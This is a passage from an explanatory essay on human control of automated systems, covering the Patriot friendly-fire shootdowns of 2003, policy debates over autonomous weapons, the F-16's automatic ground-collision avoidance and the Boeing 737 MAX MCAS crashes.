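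They also leave some doubt about who was to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command found violations of standard launch procedures but announced no discipline. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

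The agreement between the batteries deserves less weight than it got. Two people looking at the same kind of screen, fed by the same kind of radar and software, can easily make the same mistake. Their reports would have been stronger evidence if one had come from a different sensor or from someone in contact with the aircraft.

### What a veto is worth

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for accepting a machine's judgment without checking it. Hawley uses a broader term, "automation misuse", for unwarranted trust and reliance, and reports that investigators identified it as a major contributor to the Patriot incidents. The Army had encouraged this misuse through its training. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that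 their skill at tracking other air traffic had atrophied. An Army board also criticised training that rewarded "rote drills" over critical thinking.

Bias is only part of the explanation, because a crew with nothing to check against may be right to accept the machine's answer. The war's own figures show why. Patriots engaged nine real ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, of which 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, were against real threats. Suppose a crew knows only that the computer has classified a track as hostile, and that every shot hits. Never firing would be better than always firing only if

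2 × (cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft) > 9 × (cost of letting a missile through)

Vetoing a shot would make sense only if losing an aircraft were more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile land. Few commanders in 2003 would have accepted that, because they feared chemical warheads. A crew in this position should approve every shot, so its veto does not give it control.

The calculation leaves out false tracks that crews rejected, and it combines different kinds of alarm. All nine real threats were ballistic missiles. The Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile, and neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions a real attack with one. A crew trained on Iraq's actual weapons might therefore have doubted the symbol even without a data link. Such background knowledge is also independent information, and it takes no time to transmit. Theodore Postol,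 an MIT physicist and critic of the Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to shoot at any aeroplane. A rule against shooting at aeroplanes would not by itself have saved either aircraft, because the screens showed them as missiles.

Time matters mainly for what a crew can do with it. A minute is enough to glance at a second display that shows friendly flights, but probably not to reach headquarters through another battery's radio, explain the problem and wait for an answer. The F/A-18 case adds the requirement that people know what their own commands will do. By Hawley's account, the director had the authority to withhold fire and thought he was still withholding it.

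In the Tornado case, the veto did not give the battery's crew control, because they had almost no basis for using it. A veto might amount to control in a battery with working links, well-chosen threat criteria and a crew that has practised on false alarms. But Hawley doubts that any amount of training makes people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon.

### What the inquiries recommended

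The Defense Science Board found that IFF performed very poorly, air defence systems shared too little information, and the Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war. Its largely automatic protocol would have suited heavy missile attacks, but only nine missiles arrived over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amount to one per 20,500 sorties. That is a low error rate by most standards, but real targets were so scarce that there were still two false targets for every nine real ones.

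The board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, and said this would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. British recommendations dealt more with the aircraft, and included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Army then added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors encouraged crews to question the computer's classifications and showed them how. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers left their posts before they were truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. Other air defence systems have had similar accidents. Seck's *Five minutes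 of chaos* recounts how the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another aircraft in December 2024. The Navy's inquiry blamed poor awareness of the situation.

### The case for a faster machine

The Patriot also did the job the Army sent it to do. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life, and the Defense Science Board judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Any proposal to slow the system down has to consider the people those missiles threatened as well as the aircrews.

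Events after the F/A-18 was shot down support this argument. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire without its specific permission for each launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the decision effectively took the Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody died as a result.

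The problem is worse in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a track takes 20 seconds and ten missiles must be engaged within the same minute. One operator can check three. If the system needs approval to fire, the other seven get through. If it fires unless someone objects, it engages all ten, but seven of the shots are unchecked. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation, and warns that operators can also trust a machine too little. In the review of human-AI studies that Wilson and colleagues cite, which covers other kinds of decisions, adding a person made results worse where the AI was already better than people, although such studies are a weak guide to combat.

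One compromise is to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and require human approval for everything else. This would have given the Tornado more protection if the battery crew had also had better information. It would not have helped the F/A-18, which appeared on the screen as a ballistic missile when it was shot down.

### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

No treaty specifies how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued by the Pentagon in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons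 must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that US officials deliberately use the word "judgment" because they find "control" misleading, since it suggests that a person must keep steering the weapon. At the UN talks, the American delegation argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgment. Human judgment can instead go into the design, the testing and the decision about where to use the weapon.

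This is the strongest argument for the American wording, and the Tornado accident supports it. A rule that only required a person to fire the missile would not have prevented the accident. The person who could most easily have prevented it was probably whoever chose the threat criteria, long before the crew sat down at the screen.

The weakness is the word "appropriate", which sets no minimum. Hawley saw a similarly vague standard applied to air defence systems, which for about 20 years had to remain under "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined the term, and officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

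Many governments and campaigners, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore want binding rules that require *meaningful human control*. Their strongest argument is that designers cannot anticipate every situation, so somebody must understand the particular attack well enough to stop it and be accountable for it. But "meaningful" needs a definition as much as "appropriate" does. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a veto, so they would have met a definition that required only that. A stricter definition, which also required independent information and time to use it, might rule out automatic defence against a saturation attack, unless the treaty made an exception or counted the decision to switch the system on as human control.

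Not all US allies use the American wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", with that control coming from human involvement that suits the context. This qualification makes the British and American positions closer than their wording suggests.

### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, with instructions to adopt AI faster while preserving the chain of command. The 90-day deadline expired in early September, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety procedures and human input. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*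 (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

*DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the 2023 text in mid-August, and no clear public sign of a replacement has appeared since. The Pentagon is also reorganising for more autonomy. A memo reported on 2 December sets deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

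The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee offered a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028. Some states would not accept even this timetable. On 21 November the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

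The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia objected to the procedure and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. Under the compromise, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it will be binding.

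## Fighter jets that pull up when the pilot does not

A Patriot crew monitors a machine and can stop it from firing, whereas in an F-16 fighter with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a computer monitors the aircraft while the pilot flies. The computer keeps checking whether the jet still has room to avoid the ground. When almost no room is left, it takes the controls, rolls the jet upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and on the newer F-35 in 2019. Auto GCAS is one of the best-documented examples of closed-loop machine monitoring.

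### Sound aircraft, disabled pilots

Auto GCAS deals with accidents called controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In a hard turn, acceleration can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make the pilot pass out within seconds. In cloud or darkness, pilots can lose their sense of which way is up (spatial disorientation). Pilots can also concentrate so hard on a target or a faulty instrument that they stop watching their height.

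The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes an F-16's night flight over Michigan in December 2020. The pilot was dealing with a GPS fault when the jet entered cloud. The pilot became disoriented, and the jet made a series of turns and dives at up to about 600 knots before it hit a forest. The pilot died without trying to eject.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents on its web page *Auto GCAS*. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, gives the same figures. An earlier article from the laboratory, Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, puts the share of F-16 losses at roughly half, perhaps because it covers different years or aircraft.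 All three sources give the same share of deaths, which is higher than either figure for losses. This is probably in part because an unconscious or disoriented pilot, unlike one whose engine fails, does not know it is time to eject.

The Air Force already had ground warnings, which are open-loop monitors. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switch them off because too many were false. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that even an accurate warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and that a disoriented pilot may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

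An automatic system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found that the study he had received did not relate accidents to hours flown. When he added the flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

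### How the system decides when to take over

*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by Skoog, the NASA manager of the test project, describes the method. The computer uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to predict what would happen if an autopilot took over now. After a short delay, the aircraft would roll until its wings were level, pull up at 5 g (a force of five times its weight) and climb away. The prediction accounts for the jet's weight, what it is carrying and its available thrust.

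The computer also collects ground heights from a stored digital map of the area ahead. It sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a single profile. This is cautious because a peak slightly to one side counts as if it stood directly in the way.

Let C be the smallest vertical gap between the predicted escape path and this profile, and let m be a safety margin. The rule is then

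command = pilot's command, if C > m

command = escape command, if C ≤ m

C describes the escape path, not the pilot's current path. A pilot can dive straight at a hillside, and the computer will leave the controls alone as long as there is still room to pull up.

The rule also contains nothing about the pilot, so the computer does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, lost or absorbed in a bombing run. The same calculation covers every reason a pilot might fail to pull up, including ones nobody has anticipated.

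### A dive from 17,000 feet

In May 2016, a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet went into an inverted dive with its afterburner lit, while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes the cockpit video. The descent began at 17,000 feet, with the nose 55 degrees below the horizon. The automatic recovery started at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. According to Shapiro, the jet descended to just under 4,400 feet.

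A simple calculation comes close to those figures. A speed of 650 knots is 1,097 feet per second, so in a 55-degree dive the jet loses 1,097 × sin 55°, or about 900 feet of height, every second. If its speed V stays constant, a pull-up at n times gravity from a dive angle θ costs

height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

With V = 1,097 feet per second, g = 32.2 feet per second squared, n = 5 and θ = 55°, the jet loses about 3,800 feet in the pull-up. If we assume that the delay and the roll add one second, it loses another 900 feet, for a total of 4,700. The real jet lost a little over 4,300. Lockheed Martin says that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the autopilot, which would have shortened the recovery.

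Now suppose that the same dive takes place over flat ground and that the margin m is 900 feet, an invented figure.

| Height above ground | Clearance of the escape path (C) | Time left before escape is impossible | Command that reaches the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ft | 3,300 ft | 3.7 seconds | Pilot's |
| 6,500 ft | 1,800 ft | 2.0 seconds | Pilot's |
| 5,600 ft | 900 ft | 1.0 second | Escape |
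| 4,700 ft | 0 ft | None | Too late for either |

At 5,600 feet, the jet is 6.2 seconds from hitting the ground, but only one second of the time budget is left. That is enough time for a computer that has already worked out the escape to act, but not for an instructor to notice the problem, call the student and get a response.

A fixed margin in feet would be impractical, because a pilot flying level at 500 feet would always be inside a 900-foot margin. Skoog's team therefore measured performance in time, using the "available reaction time" in the third column, which puts steep and shallow dives on the same scale. The real system also allows for errors in its map, navigation and predictions. *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, says the student's jet recovered with a few thousand feet to spare. Either the real margin was much larger than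 900 feet in such a fast dive, or the student's own pull added to it.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks below the other two. To do no harm, the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed what the jet or pilot can withstand, or otherwise put either in danger. To avoid interfering, it must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

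This order puts avoiding false interventions ahead of catching every hazard. A pilot whom the system fails to save is no worse off than in a jet without it, but a false intervention can endanger a flight that was going well, for instance by pulling the jet up into an aircraft above it. Fighter pilots also often fly close to the ground on purpose, so an overly sensitive system could interfere often.

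Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off. Suppose the system prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, and a more sensitive version would prevent all of them. If the sensitive version annoyed pilots so much that they had it switched off in more than 2% of the dives that needed it, more of them would die than with the current version. The history of ground warnings suggests that pilots could easily switch it off that often.

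The ranking has a drawback. The computer does not monitor the pilot, so it has to be equally cautious about intervening whether the pilot is alert or unconscious, even though an unconscious pilot would benefit from almost any recovery, however early.

Auto GCAS mostly avoids the usual trade-off between the two errors because pilots who know where they are pull up well before the last possible moment. To measure this gap, test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the gap the "nuisance budget". It runs from the point at which pilots no longer consider a recovery premature to the point at which the hardest possible pull only just clears the ground, so a recovery that starts within it avoids both errors.

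The manoeuvre also has to be forceful, because a gentle climb would need to begin earlier, when a pilot might still have a good reason to be diving. The 5-g pull with level wings also matches how pilots already train to recover.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. These pilots had extensive experience with it, and Skoog co-wrote the study, so the interviews are better evidence of why the system was designed this way than of what pilots in ordinary squadrons think. Skoog told NASA that fighter pilots resisted the system at first but changed their minds within weeks of its arrival.

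### What the pilot can override

The pilot flies the jet by default and has final authority. Lockheed Martin says the system has an override, and Lyons and colleagues note pilots can turn it on or off during operations. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as a takeover approaches, so a pilot who is paying attention can pull up first. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also start a recovery themselves.

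The override protects pilots from a faulty system, but it could also let a disoriented pilot cancel a correct recovery because it feels wrong. Lyons and colleagues are more concerned that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The 98% figure is based on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

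### Flight tests and lives saved

Engineers spent 22 years developing automatic collision avoidance on a research F-16. By 2009 the system had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog credits it with saving the research aircraft in 1995.

In the final tests, which began in 2009, crews dived at level ground and mountains around Edwards Air Force Base in California. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the jet's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight. The team simulated every run beforehand. The first runs left at least four seconds of available reaction time, and later ones reduced it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, unless the crew wanted to stop sooner. Controllers on the ground could call off a run at any point. According to Shapiro, the tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups, with no failures.

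Crews repeated similar dives in carefully prepared conditions, so those pull-ups were not independent trials. If they had been, a standard rule of thumb would put the failure rate below 3 ÷ 1,670, or 0.18%, with 95% confidence. The tests are strong evidence that the recovery works when the equipment is working, but weaker evidence of how it performs with broken sensors or wiring.

The predicted prevention rate of 98% comes from past accidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a short web page, applies it to the 75% of F-16 pilot deaths that involve flying into the ground. These figures imply that the system could prevent about 74% (0.75 × 0.98) of all F-16 pilot deaths if every jet had it and every pilot left it on.

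Official counts of the lives saved differ, mostly because some are out of date. Wetsig reported that the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, most recently in July 2020, and the laboratory's undated page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The most recent dated figure, from 2 December 2026, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, which NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service, so it has already saved more lives than forecast.

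Counting a pull-up as a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed. The Arizona case leaves little doubt, but a pilot who was only distracted might have looked up in time. The counts also leave out unwanted pull-ups, so they do not show how many occurred for each life saved.

Other fleets are adopting the system anyway. The Air Force began installing it on F-35s seven years ahead of schedule, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and the F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime. Israel is about to add it to its F-16s. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

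### Crashes it did not prevent

In May 2023, an F-16 took off in South Korea in rain and thick cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) summarises the official investigation. Eleven seconds after take-off, part of the electrical system failed. In less than half a minute the jet lost its inertial navigation system, the horizon lines on its main display, its radio and Auto GCAS. The main and standby instruments then gave conflicting readings of which way was up, and the pilot became disoriented. The jet came out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, and the pilot ejected safely at 710 feet.

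Engineers built Auto GCAS for this kind of emergency, but the power failure that disoriented the pilot had also disabled the monitor. Past accidents in which the aircraft was working properly can't reveal this weakness. A backup is much less useful if it depends on the same power and sensors as what it backs up.

Still, a monitor without reliable data on the aircraft's attitude should leave the controls alone, because a roll to "wings level" based on a false horizon could itself cause a crash. Auto GCAS therefore includes integrity checks, and it should manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The Boeing 737 MAX system that overrode its pilots shows the danger of a monitor acting on bad data.

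Other crashes happen because the aircraft lacks the system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The Americans released new flight-control software for testing in July.

The Aviationist notes that the F-16 version of the system can't move the throttle, so it may be unable to carry out a recovery that requires less power. It also doesn't prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to Wetsig.

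### Minimal intervention

Control theorists have a general version of the Auto GCAS rule, which they call the minimal intervention principle. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, start from the idea of an inevitable collision state, a situation in which a crash will follow whatever anyone does. A person's command reaches the machine unchanged unless it would lead to such a state. Otherwise the controller substitutes the closest safe command:

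u = the command v in S(x) that is closest to u_h

Here u_h is the person's command, x is the machine's current state, and S(x) is the set of commands that keep the machine out of inevitable collision states.

Broad and colleagues could not check every possible future, so their controller samples a range of commands, predicts where each would lead and discards the unsafe ones. It considered more than 10,000 paths at each step, up to 100 times a second. They tested it with 20 people who steered a simulated race car and a balancing robot however they liked. The controller improved safety without any information about the users' goals, and user satisfaction remained high. Because crashing a simulated car harms no one, the result is weak evidence of how people would feel about such a controller in a real emergency.

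Broad and colleagues' controller changes a command as little as possible, so a driver heading for a wall might feel only a nudge. Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command completely, but it minimizes its intervention by waiting until almost the last moment and keeping control only briefly. This suits fighter pilots, who would rather have a rare violent pull-up than small corrections on every low pass.

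*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) uses another common method, the control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. In its simplest form, the controller allows only commands that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant, so the closer h is to zero, the more slowly it can fall. False interventions are a particular concern because the method can restrict a pilot while the aircraft is still some distance from the ground. Altunkaya and Ozkol argue that earlier research neglected this problem, and they adjust the barrier to the flight conditions to avoid it.

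Software engineers use a form of run-time assurance called a *runtime shield*, which replaces any output that would break a safety rule. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) requires a shield to keep every rule, change outputs only when necessary and return control as soon as it can. Returning control can be difficult. In the paper's example, an operator tells a drone to stay in a dangerous zone, and the shield sends it out because the rules allow only two time steps there. The planning software continues as if the drone had stayed, so its next command makes no sense from the drone's real position and the shield has to step in again, which can repeat endlessly. The paper's solution is a shield that uses any chance the operator's later commands offer to make the plan and the drone's position match again.

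Auto GCAS avoids most of this trouble by returning control when the jet is climbing. The Arizona student woke up confused and needed perhaps 30 seconds to regain control. If the system had returned the jet in level flight just above the ground, the student might have crashed.

All of these methods depend on a reliable model of the machine and its current state, which the jet in South Korea lost when its navigation system failed. They also need an escape maneuver known to work. An F-16 can nearly always roll upright and pull hard, but a less powerful aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge and have to turn away from it. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, therefore developed and flight-tested a version with several escape paths. The computer can then wait to take control until even the best remaining path reaches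 the margin.

The hazard also has to be something a computer can calculate. The ground is ideal because it stays still and engineers can map it in advance. Another aircraft is harder to predict because its pilot may turn at any moment. In 2017 the Air Force Research Laboratory successfully flight-tested a system to prevent collisions with the ground and with other aircraft, but Wetsig reported that it could not enter service without a fast, encrypted data link for jets to share their positions. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a harder problem, because no map or flight-path prediction could settle whether a symbol on the screen was an enemy missile or a returning British aircraft.

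## The Boeing 737 MAX system that overrode its pilots

The F-16's collision system takes the controls briefly and then gives them back. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner, was also a closed-loop monitor, but it could act repeatedly on the same false reading. In October 2018 and March 2019 it pushed two airliners into dives that killed all 346 people on board. Both crews tried to counter it, and one of them succeeded for several minutes.

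### What MCAS measured and moved

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up further when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing adjusted the aircraft's shape and added software, called MCAS, to lower the nose in these conditions. It designed MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

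MCAS measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the nose turns with the airflow and supplies the reading. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, sets out the original design. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted (flaps are the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing). On any one flight it used only one of the two vanes. In simplified form, the rule was

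if α > α_limit, move the stabiliser to push the nose down

where α is the measured angle and α_limit depends on the aircraft's speed. The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at the tail, which pivots as a whole. Pilots adjust it, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The cockpit scale runs from 0 to about 17 units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

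MCAS did not monitor the pilots, but it stopped if one of them pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the measured angle was still too high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim each time.

Boeing also removed a simpler override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, so a pilot who instinctively pulls back when the nose drops also stops the stabiliser movement that is lowering it. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this override whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still use the trim switches, or two cutout switches on the central console that disconnect the trim motor.

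### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut power to the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. They reported some of the faults afterwards, but not that they had used the cutout switches.

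A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, activated and stayed on for most of the flight. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Two minutes later, with the flaps fully retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, but they retracted them again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of why.

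MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain repeatedly countered it while the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Looking for that checklist was a reasonable response to the displays, but it was the wrong one for stopping MCAS. Meanwhile, air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings.

The flight recorder shows how uneven the contest was. In one eight-second activation MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.0 units, or 0.25 units per second. The captain once needed eight seconds on the switch to move it back by 1.6 units, or 0.2 per second. The pilots' switches run the motor at its slower speed when the flaps are in, while MCAS used the faster one. To break even, a pilot therefore had to trim for

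0.25 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25 seconds

for every second that MCAS ran. The captain roughly kept up. About a minute before the crash, he asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline has the reply "I have control" six seconds later and no exchange about the trim.

| Time before the recording ended | What moved the stabiliser | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 54 seconds | MCAS, for 8 seconds | 3.4 units, down from 5.4 |
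| 46 seconds | First officer, for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 seconds | MCAS, for 3 seconds, then first officer, for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 35 seconds | First officer, for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 seconds | MCAS, for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 18 seconds | First officer, for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 seconds | MCAS, for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

MCAS ran for about 24 seconds in total, including a last activation as the recording ended. The first officer trimmed for 10 seconds, including two more seconds, but would have needed about 30 to offset MCAS. By the end he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

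The crew had more than nine minutes between the system's first activation and the crash, but they had to repeat the same correction for much of that time. Once their corrections became too short, they had less than a minute left.

KNKT found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned the system. KNKT also identified other failures, including a test that did not detect the faulty sensor and an incomplete report from the previous flight.

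### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. If a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down trim, pilots were to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The NTSB later concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The captain's stick shaker started, the two sets of instruments showed different readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds after the flaps were retracted.

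The captain trimmed back only partway. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully cancelled that movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first one. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them.

This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column, and they could now move the stabiliser only by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, a sign that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

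Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the crash. The Ethiopian final report blamed only Boeing, and American and French investigators criticised it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB also called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. If the crew restored the power, they departed from the FAA's instruction. But the instruction had a serious weakness as a fallback, because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the easiest way to undo what it had already done.

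### The assumption that pilots would respond at once

Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the design needs.

The NTSB traced the rating to Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing expected them to recognise the movement readily, counter it with the column, and trim away the extra force immediately. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to identify it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for that fault, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing assumed the first reaction would take about four seconds.

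The Lion Air captain began to trim 11 seconds after the first activation started, and the Ethiopian captain after about 12. They may have pulled on the column sooner, so they may have noticed the problem earlier. But the system moves the stabiliser at 0.25 units per second, so a four-second activation moves it by one unit. The first activation on the Lion Air flight moved it by 2.3 units.

Expecting pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser was probably the more damaging mistake. Boeing had assumed the nose-down movement would be continuous, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later, so each correction seemed to work.

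Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The tests did not include the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings about speed or altitude. The crews of the two flights had to identify several problems at once instead of one.

Most MAX aircraft also lacked the "AOA DISAGREE" message, the alert that would have pointed most directly to the sensor. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but by mistake the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The message might not have saved flight 610, since the checklist for it gave pilots nothing to do. But if it had appeared on the flight from Denpasar,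 it could have directed mechanics to the sensor before the aircraft flew again.

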